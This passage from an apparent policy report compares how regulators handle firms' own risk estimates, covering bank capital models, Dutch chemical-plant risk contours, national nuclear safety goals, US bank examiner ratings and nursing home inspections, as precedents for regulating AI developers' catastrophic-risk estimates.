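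Supervisors' findings support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In the EBA's latest survey, which covered 87 institutions, supervisors judged that around 10–13% of the estimates in several portfolios were too low without good reason. The share judged too high without good reason rarely exceeded 5%. However, EU law specifically requires supervisors to correct underestimates, so they may look harder for those.

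The EBA also has evidence that European banks as a whole aren't understating risk. On average, the default probabilities they use to calculate regulatory capital exceed the default rates of the past ten years in every category of loan. That gap could be shrinking for some retail loans, since defaults have in some cases risen faster than the estimates since 2022. The regulatory probabilities are also mostly higher than the ones the same banks use in their financial accounts. At the median bank, the accounting figure was about 81% of the regulatory one for company loans and 63% for mortgages. This difference doesn't show which figure is more accurate, because regulatory estimates include minimum values and a margin for error that the accounts leave out.

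These tests all compare the estimate with something else, such as another bank's figure for the same loan, the loan's price or a count of defaults. For rare losses, a supervisor may have none of these.

### Operational risk, where banks had freedom and little data

The regulation of operational risk in banking is probably the closest precedent for letting AI developers estimate catastrophic risk in their own way. Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events. Examples include rogue trading and a flooded data centre. Allen (2024), in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change*, traces its rise to the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after unauthorised trading by one employee, Nick Leeson. The Basel standards of 2004 were the first to require banks to hold capital against operational risk.

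Basel II's operational risk rules offered banks several methods for calculating capital. The simplest set it at 15% of a bank's gross income. Under the most complex, the Advanced Measurement Approach, each bank built its own model. The rules defined the metric precisely, requiring enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, but left nearly all of the method to the bank. The model had to draw on the bank's own past losses, losses at other banks, imagined scenarios, and information about the bank's business and controls, but the rules didn't specify how to combine them.

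The trouble with such a metric is that no bank has a thousand years of records. Suppose a bank knows from experience that its yearly losses exceed €100 million about once in ten years. To get from there to the one-in-a-thousand year, it has to assume a shape for the rare losses. One common choice makes the probability of a year with losses above $x$ million euros

$$P(X > x) = 0.1 \left(\frac{100}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

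for any $x$ above 100. A smaller $\alpha$ means that extreme losses are more likely. With $\alpha = 2$, the one-in-a-thousand loss is €1 billion. With $\alpha = 1.5$ it is about €2.2 billion. If the bank instead assumes that losses follow an exponential curve, under which very large ones are much rarer, the answer is only €300 million. All three curves agree on the one-in-ten-year loss, and ten years of records could hardly tell them apart. A bank that prefers the lowest answer can choose it in good faith, or at least without anyone being able to prove otherwise.

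As Allen points out, banks had an incentive to keep these estimates low because the estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. In a 2008 Basel Committee survey, the typical bank with its own model held operational-risk capital of 10.8% of gross income, against the 15% required under the simplest method. The gap doesn't prove bias, because banks with better controls may have been more likely to build a model, and lower capital was part of the reward for building one.

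Allen also quotes Sands, Liao and Ma (2018), who compared how much operational risk contributed to banks' total risk-weighted assets. Some of the variation reflected differences in the banks' businesses. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, for example, mostly look after other investors' assets and do little traditional lending, so operational risk makes up more of their total. But many of the differences seemed to come from how banks and national regulators approached the calculation, not from the risk. In another passage Allen quotes, Covas and colleagues at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, called an accurate estimate of the one-in-a-thousand loss "impossible" and said that taking such estimates seriously was "silly".

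The Basel Committee proposed in 2016 to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approach, and in 2017 it adopted one formula for every bank. The bank first calculates an amount $B$ from its income and other items in its accounts. The rate is 12% on the first €1 billion of this income measure, 15% on the next €29 billion and 18% on anything above that. The formula then adjusts $B$ for the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, $L$:

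$$\text{capital} = B \times \ln\left(e - 1 + \left(\frac{15L}{B}\right)^{0.8}\right)$$

For a bank with an income measure of €20 billion, $B$ is €2.97 billion. The bank needs about €2.5 billion of capital if it has lost €100 million a year, and about €3.7 billion if it has lost €400 million a year. Two accountants using the same books should now calculate nearly the same capital requirement.

Under this formula, a country can still choose to ignore past losses by setting the adjustment to 1, as the EU has done. Both versions of the bank then need €2.97 billion, which is €0.7 billion more lenient for the worse-run bank than in a country that counts its losses, and €0.5 billion stricter for the better-run one. Neither calculation uses scenarios any longer, so a bank that discovers a serious weakness in its computer systems doesn't need more capital under the formula until the weakness costs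 it money.

The Committee made banks' figures comparable by no longer asking banks to estimate rare losses. Allen thinks measurement is still the wrong basis for some of these risks. Cyberattacks and failures of complex technology can spread in ways that past losses don't reveal, and nobody knows their probabilities. For these risks, she would rely less on risk-weighted capital and more on a simple cushion of equity and supervisors' judgement. She would also set some minimum technical standards. Her proposal gives supervisors more discretion, so it works only if they use it well.

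### A floor under the banks' numbers

For credit risk, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited how much they can save. Under the output floor, also agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. Suppose the standard methods give €100 billion for each of three banks:

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | €50 billion | €65 billion | €80 billion |
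| With the output floor | €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion | €80 billion |
| Minimum capital at 8% | €5.8 billion | €5.8 billion | €6.4 billion |

The floor protects against a bank whose model is much too optimistic, whatever the reason, and the supervisor doesn't have to prove bias. Banks with large portfolios of safe mortgages objected that it would punish them for having little risk. If Bank A's loans really are safer than Bank B's, the floor hides this. It also weakens the incentive to stay safe, because Bank A could replace good loans with riskier ones without raising its minimum capital until its own models' figure reached €72.5 billion, as long as the standard figure stayed the same.

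A floor works only if banks can't influence it through their own estimates. For complex credit trades, the rules also set a minimum for the banks' models, based on a supposedly standardised charge. But banks calculated that charge from their own estimates of defaults and losses, and the Basel Committee found in 2013 that it varied more from bank to bank than any of the models it was meant to limit.

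The 72.5% floor uses standard weights instead, but it won't apply in full for years. The EU introduced it at 50% in 2025 and will raise it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. Britain has scheduled its version for January 2027. American regulators proposed theirs in 2023, but banks opposed it heavily and it never took effect in that form.

European banks use internal models less than they used to. According to EBA, the models now cover less than half of banks' performing loans and other credit exposures, though still 57.6% at the largest institutions. For trading, EBA (2026) finds that the main measure from 43 banks' own models varies little by historical standards, while the measures for stressed markets and for defaults vary more. Part of the new standard method has an average dispersion of only 8%, which remains because banks made different choices in converting currencies and assigning shares to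 industrial sectors. Supervisors will look more closely at seven of the banks.

### One method for every Dutch plant

Dutch law limits the yearly probability that an accident at a chemical plant kills a person who stays at a given spot outside the fence. For places such as homes, the limit is one in a million. An analyst calculates where the probability reaches that limit and draws a line there on a map, and new homes have to be outside the line. Two consultants using different software could draw different lines for the same plant, so a company or a town could look for the consultant whose line suited it.

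In the 2000s the government therefore prescribed a single computer program, SAFETI-NL, and a single calculation method, set out in a manual. The manual specifies which types of accident to consider and how often standard equipment such as tanks and pipes fails. This removed the differences between programs and left companies little room to choose convenient failure rates. An official could rerun a company's calculation and expect the same result.

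The analyst still has to describe the plant, including how much ammonia a tank usually holds, how often lorries unload and how quickly the operators could close a valve. Two analysts who describe it differently will still get different results. An official can check most of these details by visiting the plant or reading its records, but a visit won't show which of two gas-cloud models is right.

Standard failure rates are also the same for well-maintained and neglected tanks, so better maintenance does little to move the line. An error in a prescribed rate affects every plant that uses it, so comparing Dutch plants won't reveal it. A new version of the rates or the program can also move the line around a plant where nothing has changed. If that puts a building plot on the wrong side of the line, its owner may find the method just as arbitrary as the consultants were.

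## How nuclear regulators differ in the numbers they require

Dutch officials prescribe both the calculation and the limit for chemical plants. Nuclear regulators calculate risk in mostly the same way, but each country decides what number, if any, the result must meet. Two regulators can therefore accept the same risk estimate and still disagree about whether the plant is safe enough.

### How engineers estimate the chance of core damage

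The shared calculation is probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), also called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid. They draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. For each system they also draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

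Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators don't restore power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, this route leads to core damage 4 times in a million years:

$$0.1 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.1 = 0.000004$$

If 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the figure rises to about 14 in a million. The two estimates of the five-step cyberattack differed for the same reason, but nuclear analysts have standard ways to account for shared causes. Several countries also use an international database of failures with shared causes, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2020), a survey of 21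 countries and Taiwan.

Analysts add up the frequencies of all such routes to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. They can then estimate the large release frequency, which covers only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material. A few countries also estimate radiation doses and deaths among the public.

A Nuclear Energy Agency survey found that most authorities follow methods developed in the United States. The United States was the only country surveyed that didn't require operators of existing plants to carry out a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), although American operators need one to take a risk-informed approach.

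### Which countries set a number

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises the results of the agency's latest survey, which draws on more than 20 national organisations. The table shows some of the highest core damage frequencies that countries accept, per reactor per year. A plant must not exceed a limit and should aim for a target (which the survey calls an "objective").

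| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 (limit) | 1 in 100,000 (limit) |
| China, South Korea, Romania, Slovenia | 1 in 10,000 (target) | 1 in 100,000 (target) |
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000 (limit) and 1 in 100,000 (target) | None listed |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 (target) | 1 in 100,000 (limit) |
| France | No number; narrow the gap with new plants | 1 in 100,000 (limit) |
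| Netherlands | 1 in a million (limit) | 1 in a million (limit) |
| India | 1 in a million (limit) | Same; no distinction listed |
| Japan, United States | 1 in 10,000 (target) | Same; no distinction listed |

Many countries are ten times stricter with new plants than with existing ones. Under the Hungarian limits, an existing plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 can keep running, but a new plant with the same frequency would not get a permit. This makes some sense, because changing a design costs much less than rebuilding a reactor.

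Some of the reported limits are uncertain. Gordon and colleagues list limits for France and India in their table, but in their text they name both among the countries that use numbers only as an indication. For existing Dutch plants, the 2020 survey listed a limit of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the latest figure. The Netherlands may have tightened its rule, or it may have answered the question differently, since the 2020 survey also listed a Dutch figure of 1 in a million under another heading.

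The paper's accompanying slides, which have the same title (Roewekamp, Gordon and Dang, 2026), list Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden as countries whose regulators set no numerical criteria. All four still use probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Belgium made it compulsory in 2011, and Germany has detailed national guidance on how to do it. Spain does have numerical criteria for changes to a plant, but not for the plant's total risk.

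Sweden requires each operator to choose and justify its own criteria, much as current AI rules do with developers. Swedish operators have chosen core damage targets between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Letting them choose produced this tenfold range even though the assessment method is mature and there are only a few operators.

### What counts as a large release

Large release frequencies are harder to compare because countries define a large release differently. The table gives some of the definitions that Gordon and colleagues collected. A terabecquerel (TBq) is a unit of radioactivity, and caesium-137 is a long-lived substance that can make land unusable for decades.

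| Country | What counts | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | More than 100 TBq of caesium-137 | 1 in 2 million |
| Canada, new plants | More than 100 TBq of caesium-137, or enough to require long-term relocation | 1 in a million |
| Sweden (operators' own) | More than 0.1% of the core's contents | 1 in 10 million |
| Czech Republic (operator's own), existing plants | More than 1% of the caesium-137 within ten hours of fuel damage | 1 in 100,000 |
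| France, new plants | "Unacceptable consequences", not defined | "Negligible" |

Suppose a reactor core contains 250,000 TBq of caesium-137 and an accident releases 200 TBq. Finland would count this as a large release, but it is only 0.08% of the caesium in the core, which is just below the Swedish criterion and far below the Czech one. A release of 3,000 TBq after 20 hours would be large in both Finland and Sweden but too late to count in the Czech Republic. Because the definitions differ, Sweden's 1 in 10 million isn't simply five times as strict as Finland's 1 in 2 million.

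The numbers also cover different causes. India allows a large early release only once in 10 million years, but this limit applies only to faults inside the plant while it runs at full power. The French core damage limit of 1 in 100,000 covers all types of failure and hazard except malicious acts. A plant in an area with frequent earthquakes could meet the Indian limit easily and still face a serious risk from earthquakes.

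Regulators could avoid some of these difficulties by counting deaths, but they don't count those in the same way either. The Dutch criterion for an accident that kills $n$ people, where $n$ is more than 10, is a yearly frequency of

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{n^2}$$

The Dutch figure for 100 deaths is 1 in 10 million, the same as the stricter of two British targets. But the British figure includes people who die of cancer years later, while the Dutch one covers only deaths from acute radiation injury. Britain also counts the whole site, so two reactors on one site share a target, whereas South Korea assesses the risk of death separately for each reactor.

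South Africa's regulator set a figure for the whole country, an average risk to the population of 1 in 10 million a year from all nuclear facilities. It assumed that there would never be more than ten sites and allowed each site a tenth of that risk.

### The American goals and their substitutes

American and British regulators use the same analysis differently. *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011), a review by the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), covers both systems. National regulators work together in MDEP towards common requirements for reactors.

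After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required many safety improvements and wanted a better way to judge whether more were necessary. In 1986 it declared that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and it defined "significant" using two comparisons. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer due to all other causes.

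Using data from the early 1980s, the NRC calculated acceptable risks of 1 in 2 million a year for prompt deaths and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer deaths. These goals are proportional to background risk, so if better medicine halved the number of cancer deaths from other causes, the acceptable cancer risk from a reactor would also halve, even though nothing at the plant had changed. MDEP points out that background risks have probably fallen since the NRC did the calculation, but the old figures are still in use.

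Estimating deaths requires assumptions about the weather, evacuation and medical care, so the NRC adopted two substitutes that depend mostly on the plant. These are a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They suit water-cooled reactors but may mean little for designs in which a core melt is hard to define.

Even the same American number can mean different things, depending on which equipment is counted. When the NRC certified the AP1000, a newer water-cooled design, it expected a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 counting only the equipment formally classed as safety systems. Counting the plant's other pumps and power supplies as well would give a lower frequency, which could meet a European target of 1 in 100,000 even though the American number looks ten times as lenient.

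American operators can also use PSA to support requests for licence changes, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets criteria for how much a change may increase the risk. Mexico and Taiwan use the same criteria, and Spain, Romania and South Korea use similar ones. If the core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the South Korean regulator allows an increase of less than 1 in a million, examines increases of up to 1 in 100,000 in detail, and refuses anything larger.

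Countries differ more on how much risk a change to a plant may add than on how much total risk a plant may pose. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 30 in a million and the operator wants to make a change that would add 0.8 in a million.

| Country | Rule on increases in core damage frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Less than 5 in a million | Allowed |
| South Korea | Less than 1 in a million | Allowed |
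| Slovenia | Less than 0.1 in a million | Not allowed |
| Switzerland | Less than 0.1 in a million, and the plant's average must be below 1 in 100,000 | Fails both conditions |
| Hungary | No increase | Not allowed |

Some countries use a PSA only to add requirements. Others, as MDEP explains, also let operators drop a requirement if the PSA shows that it does little for safety. Operators in the second group of countries have more to gain from a low risk estimate, so their regulators probably need to check the PSA more carefully.

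### The British duty and its targets

British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. MDEP traces this duty to 1878, long before PSA. The duty applies however low the risk already is, so an operator with a very safe plant must still make a cheap improvement.

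The regulator uses pairs of numbers, a Basic Safety Level and a much stricter Basic Safety Objective, to decide where to direct its attention. New plants should at least meet the level. Once a plant meets the objective, the regulator generally stops seeking improvements itself, though the operator's duty to seek them continues. For the risk of death to a person outside the site, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million a year. Other pairs cover radiation doses and accidents that kill at least 100 people.

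The Health and Safety Executive, then the nuclear regulator's parent body, based the tolerable risk for the public on deaths in road accidents. The comparison is familiar, but officials count road deaths, while a PSA calculates the risk of accidents that have mostly never happened. MDEP warns against treating PSA results as accurate measures comparable with road accident data.

Britain's 1992 safety principles set a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 and a target of 1 in 100,000, but the 2006 version dropped both. The remaining targets are for doses and deaths, so a British operator has to extend its analysis beyond the reactor to show that it meets them.

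### One plant under both systems

Suppose a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) puts a plant's core damage frequency at 3 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that one in ten of these accidents would cause a large early release and expose somebody outside the site to more than 1,000 millisieverts, enough to make that person ill soon afterwards. The frequency of such a release is then 3 in a million a year.

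| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, 3 in 100,000 | Meets the target of 1 in 10,000 | No target |
| Severe release, 3 in a million | Meets the target of 1 in 100,000 | Meets the level of 1 in 10,000 but not the objective of 1 in a million |
| Further improvements | The safety goals give no reason to demand any | The operator must make all that are reasonably practicable |
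| Change that adds 0.8 in a million to core damage | Probably small enough to consider | The operator must show that avoiding the increase isn't reasonably practicable |

A filter that removes radioactive material from escaping gas might halve the frequency of severe releases. If such a release would cost £100 billion, the filter is worth £150,000 a year, or £4.5 million over 30 years. If the filter costs £3 million, a British operator has to install it. At £20 million, the cost is more than four times the benefit, and the operator and the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. At £500 million, the operator can almost certainly refuse.

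Under British policy, however, the operator can't use this calculation to argue against good practice. If similar plants normally have the filter, the operator may have to pay the £20 million anyway, so the decision still depends on what the regulator considers normal, even though the targets are numerical.

The American approach is sometimes the stricter one. Another plant might have a core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 and a containment building strong enough that only one accident in 1,000 leads to a severe release. It would miss the American core damage target by a factor of two, but its severe release frequency of 1 in 5 million would be well within the British objective. Each regulator would still apply its engineering rules, but their numerical criteria would lead them to focus on different plants.

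### Attempts to agree

Western European regulators have agreed more on how to analyse risk than on numerical targets. In 2008 their association, WENRA, published reference levels for existing reactors in 18 areas, from management to fire protection. One level calls for a probabilistic safety assessment of every plant design, covering core damage and releases, all modes of operation and all relevant initiating events. An operator can therefore no longer lower its risk estimate by leaving out shutdown periods. But the objectives WENRA drafted for new reactors around 2010 were qualitative, with no agreed numerical targets.

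Regulators comparing very detailed requirements, such as temperatures inside the reactor vessel, had found the differences hard to resolve because each country had derived its rules from different assumptions. MDEP proposed starting instead from a general goal that everyone could accept, that a plant should add only a small fraction to the risks people already face. Regulators would then derive more specific goals in stages, down to targets for a particular reactor type. The review deliberately left the numbers open and advised that they "should always guide rather than decide!"

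The numbers for new plants have converged anyway. By 1999, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 for new plants, and MDEP reported in 2011 that most countries applied it. Gordon and colleagues still find it typical in 2026, along with 1 in a million for large releases. More countries now also require a PSA. France made it part of the regulatory safety case in 2012, and the Czech Republic made it compulsory in 2017.

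Countries still disagree about whether a number is binding, how strict to be with old plants and what counts as a large release. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a project to make safety goals more consistent, due to finish at the end of 2019, but the 2026 survey finds that countries still differ significantly in how they define and use them. Most of the numbers also apply to one reactor at a time, although the Fukushima accident of 2011 involved several at once. Six reactors that each meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 could together have a core damage frequency close to 6 in 100,000.

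The United States has recently moved towards letting applicants propose the numbers. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary new way to license reactors (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Applicants propose their own risk metrics and the values those metrics should meet, but the values must be acceptable to the NRC (Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). For the analysis, they can use PSA, another systematic method or a combination, according to the NRC's *Part 53* page.

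The change is meant to accommodate designs for which core damage is a poor measure. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called the proposal a departure from the NRC's earlier use of risk metrics but said it could complete a system that works for any reactor type. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the final rule for having no single definition of "safe enough". The rule refers to the 1986 health objectives but doesn't make them binding, so applicants have more flexibility but less certainty about what the NRC will accept.

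The NRC may extend this approach. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed adding risk-informed alternatives to its older, more prescriptive licensing rules. A final decision is expected around the end of the year. That same July, the NRC also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which is closely related to the British duty. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC thought its current standards were too subjective and likely to produce overly cautious assessments. Although this second proposal concerns radiation protection rather than accident frequencies, it would move American regulation further from the British approach.

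### Different safety or different paperwork

A strict number makes a plant safer only if the plant would otherwise have missed it. Countries in the 2020 survey reported core damage frequencies of roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Plants in that range already meet a target of 1 in 10,000 by a wide margin, so tightening it to 1 in 50,000 would change nothing. A limit of 1 in a million, like the Dutch one, could still force an operator to make changes or revise its analysis.

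Comparing the reported frequencies may not show whether strict countries have safer plants. The Nuclear Energy Agency advises caution because the estimates also differ in the hazards they include, their level of detail and their assumptions. Its survey didn't collect enough information to separate these causes of variation. A country that requires a thorough PSA could report more risk than one that allows a superficial PSA, only because its analysts found more of the risks.

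New designs have much lower estimated frequencies than most operating plants and face stricter criteria. Designers may have aimed for the stricter numbers, or regulators may have chosen numbers the new designs could already meet. The estimates come mostly from plants with little operating experience, so the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

Accident records can't settle the question either. A country with 50 reactors has a 98% chance of going 40 years without core damage if each reactor's core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, and an 82% chance if it is 1 in 10,000.

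All these countries also rely on engineering rules that don't depend on the PSA result. The main one is defence in depth, which requires several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. A reactor sold abroad may also have to meet the design rules of its supplier's country. South Africa, for example, has typically enforced those rules and then checked that the plant also meets South African risk limits. Two plants can therefore have much the same equipment even if their regulators require different numbers.

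The scope of a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) may matter more than the number it has to meet. Before Fukushima, studies of external hazards usually paid considerable attention to earthquakes but covered floods and tsunamis less consistently. If analysts leave out a large tsunami, the plant can meet a limit of 1 in a million as easily as one of 1 in 10,000. The accident led many countries to extend their analyses to more hazards, shut-down reactors and spent fuel pools.

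Some of that work led to physical changes at the plants. In 2015 Taiwan reinforced structures and equipment after updating its earthquake analysis, and a Czech update the same year led to stronger turbine hall walls. Operators set the core damage criteria in both places, so a number set by the regulator can't have been the reason for these changes.

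## Whether supervisors applying the same rule reach the same result

Nuclear regulators reach different verdicts partly because their countries have set different criteria. Testing whether supervisors themselves differ requires several of them to judge the same firm under the same rule, and regulators rarely agree to that. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) suggests one reason is that a study finding officials' judgements arbitrary would help companies challenge rulings in court. Some of the few direct comparisons come from American banks and from nursing homes in several countries.

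### The same bank under two examiners

An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from a state or the federal government. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both send examiners who read the loan files, question the managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They use the same scale, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from merging with another bank.

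Average ratings under each kind of supervisor wouldn't show which is stricter, because banks can change supervisors by changing their charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, after its supervisors had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. If weak banks look for lenient supervisors, a lenient supervisor could give many bad ratings.

A 1994 law meant to cut red tape accidentally created a better test. It let state and federal examiners take turns at healthy state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller ones. The calendar determines who comes next, whatever condition the bank is in, so over thousands of visits federal and state examiners should find banks in about the same health. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare each bank's federal and state ratings,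 drawing on 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010.

Federal ratings were worse by 0.095 points on average, as if federal examiners agreed with state examiners on about nine banks in ten and rated the tenth a full point worse. Because a bank's rating seldom changes, this gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. The gap was largest for management (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion. Examiners still differed by 0.074 points on capital, even though banks report it as a ratio.

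The difference is easier to see in who changed the ratings:

| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners are almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The ratio is about 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for serious ones. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit.

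Banks also reported slightly more capital, lower profits and more bad loans after a federal examination. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest rose by 0.038 percentage points, from an average of 1.16%. The examiners probably made banks admit to losses they had been slow to report, since a federal visit presumably doesn't cause borrowers to stop paying. Some banks began to adjust their books in the six months before a federal visit. If that improved their federal ratings, the real difference between the examiners is larger than 0.095.

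### Too strict or too lenient

The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected to an early draft of the study, saying the researchers had misunderstood how examinations work. It said state and federal examiners share information, often visit banks together and nearly always agree on a joint rating, so a rating can't simply be attributed to one of them. But cooperation should pull the two sets of ratings together, so if it affected the results, examiners working separately would differ by more than the study found. The result also held when the researchers left out the larger FDIC banks, which the two agencies examine jointly.

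CSBS also noted that in the draft the FDIC was more likely both to upgrade and to downgrade banks, which would make it more active, not just stricter. In the 2013 version, however, the states made 54% of the upgrades at those banks, so the finding about upgrades seems less secure than the much larger one about downgrades.

The association also argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. A state examiner may know that a local employer is about to expand, while a federal examiner may have seen the same kind of loan go bad in five other states. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the agencies they were comparing.

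Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that the states were too lenient. In states with a wider gap between federal and state ratings, more banks failed, banks repaid less of the government's bailout money, and the assets of troubled banks sold for less. Banks that federal regulators had rated unusually harshly compared with state regulators were also more likely to become "problem banks" later.

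This evidence is suggestive at best. A "problem bank" is one rated 4 or 5, and those ratings come from the same supervisors, so the last result partly uses one strict rating to predict another. Failures are a more independent measure, but a recession could both cause banks to fail and make state examiners more lenient. The link with failures also disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues included all four measures at once. They acknowledge that the best number of problem banks is above zero, because a banking system with none would probably take too little risk. In 2013 they wrote that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the version published in 2014 they claim only that it "may" do so.

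Federal agencies don't always agree with one another either. CSBS cites the minutes of an FDIC meeting in November 2008, when Citigroup was close to running out of cash. The company's liquidity rating was 3, the middle of the scale, although its main federal supervisor was on the verge of having to close its national banks. The head of that agency explained that the rating was based on the rescue the meeting was about to approve. The FDIC's chairman replied that her agency didn't rate liquidity that way at any other bank.

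### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

Bank examiners all use the same scale, so their ratings can't show whether more detailed rules would make supervisors more consistent. Braithwaite and Braithwaite studied that question by comparing nursing home regulation in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, such as that a home should be homelike and that staff should respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and with state rules added, most inspectors had to check over a thousand. The researchers were at first embarrassed by the Australian standards and doubted that anyone could apply them consistently.

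Researchers tested whether inspectors applying the same standards would give the same ratings in 50 nursing homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three, and the nurse and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards. Both rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88% of the homes. Their total ratings across all 31 standards had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

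American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes, with much worse results:

| Place | Homes | Time between visits | Violations that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all those cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of all those cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of those the official team cited |

The second team found more violations than the first in both Wisconsin and Tennessee, and twice as many in Tennessee. Homes should fix some of their problems after an inspection, so changes at the homes don't explain the low figures in these states.

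The American percentages can't be compared directly with the Australian ones, though. Suppose two teams each check 500 rules and find 20 violations, five of which are the same. Only 25% of the first team's violations are on the second team's list, but the teams agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. By the second measure, they look more consistent than the Australians. But two teams that each picked 20 rules at random would agree on about 92%, because both would mark almost every rule as met. Australian inspectors couldn't reach high agreement so easily, since 12 of the 31 standards were each met by fewer than half of the homes. After allowing for chance, the Australians still seem to have been more consistent.

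It is less clear that the broad standards were the reason. Nobody applied the 31 standards and the 500 rules to the same homes. The nurse and the team in each home also worked in the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different states would often disagree. Australia had also worked hard to build a shared understanding of the standards, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

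There is a little evidence from within countries. In Wisconsin, two-person teams using only 11 criteria agreed fairly well on the quality of care, with a reliability of 0.78. In Britain, two researchers tested a checklist in 48 residential homes, with four weeks between inspections. Its reliability was 0.38, rising to 0.67 when they kept only the most reliable items. Removing the least reliable items should raise reliability anyway, so the increase is little evidence about short checklists in general. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", although they would be surprised if it were wrong.

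Inspectors who agree with one another can also all miss the same errors. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found errors in at least 10% of cases. Australian inspectors didn't make this check on their first visit, so they agreed with one another but missed the errors.

### How more rules can mean less agreement

The researchers watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States, and their best explanation for the American results comes from what they saw. Nobody can check a thousand rules in one visit, so the American inspectors looked for problems, searched for a rule that each problem broke, and then ticked "met" for everything else, often without discussing it. One inspector said they used about 10% of the state rules again and again. The rules that got attention depended on who was on the team. A pharmacist, for example, tended to find pharmacy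 violations. One team marked every food rule as met because the food problems looked so serious that it wanted to leave them for a dietician two weeks later.

A long list of rules also gave inspectors more discretion. If staff had wrongly tied a resident to a chair, an inspector could cite the rule on restraints, following doctors' orders or freedom of movement, or all three. One inspector explained to Braithwaite and Braithwaite that the choice could make the same problem a repeat offence or leave it with no real consequences.

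Detailed rules sometimes conflicted with their purpose, and the result then depended on how much the inspector cared about that purpose. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither could use a toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting. The inspector allowed the arrangement but warned the managers that one of his colleagues might not. In New York, inspectors were supposed to judge the treatment of a bedsore from the resident's chart. One inspector also watched the treatment and saw that it was inadequate. She and her colleague disagreed, and the evaluators blamed her extra work for the disagreement.

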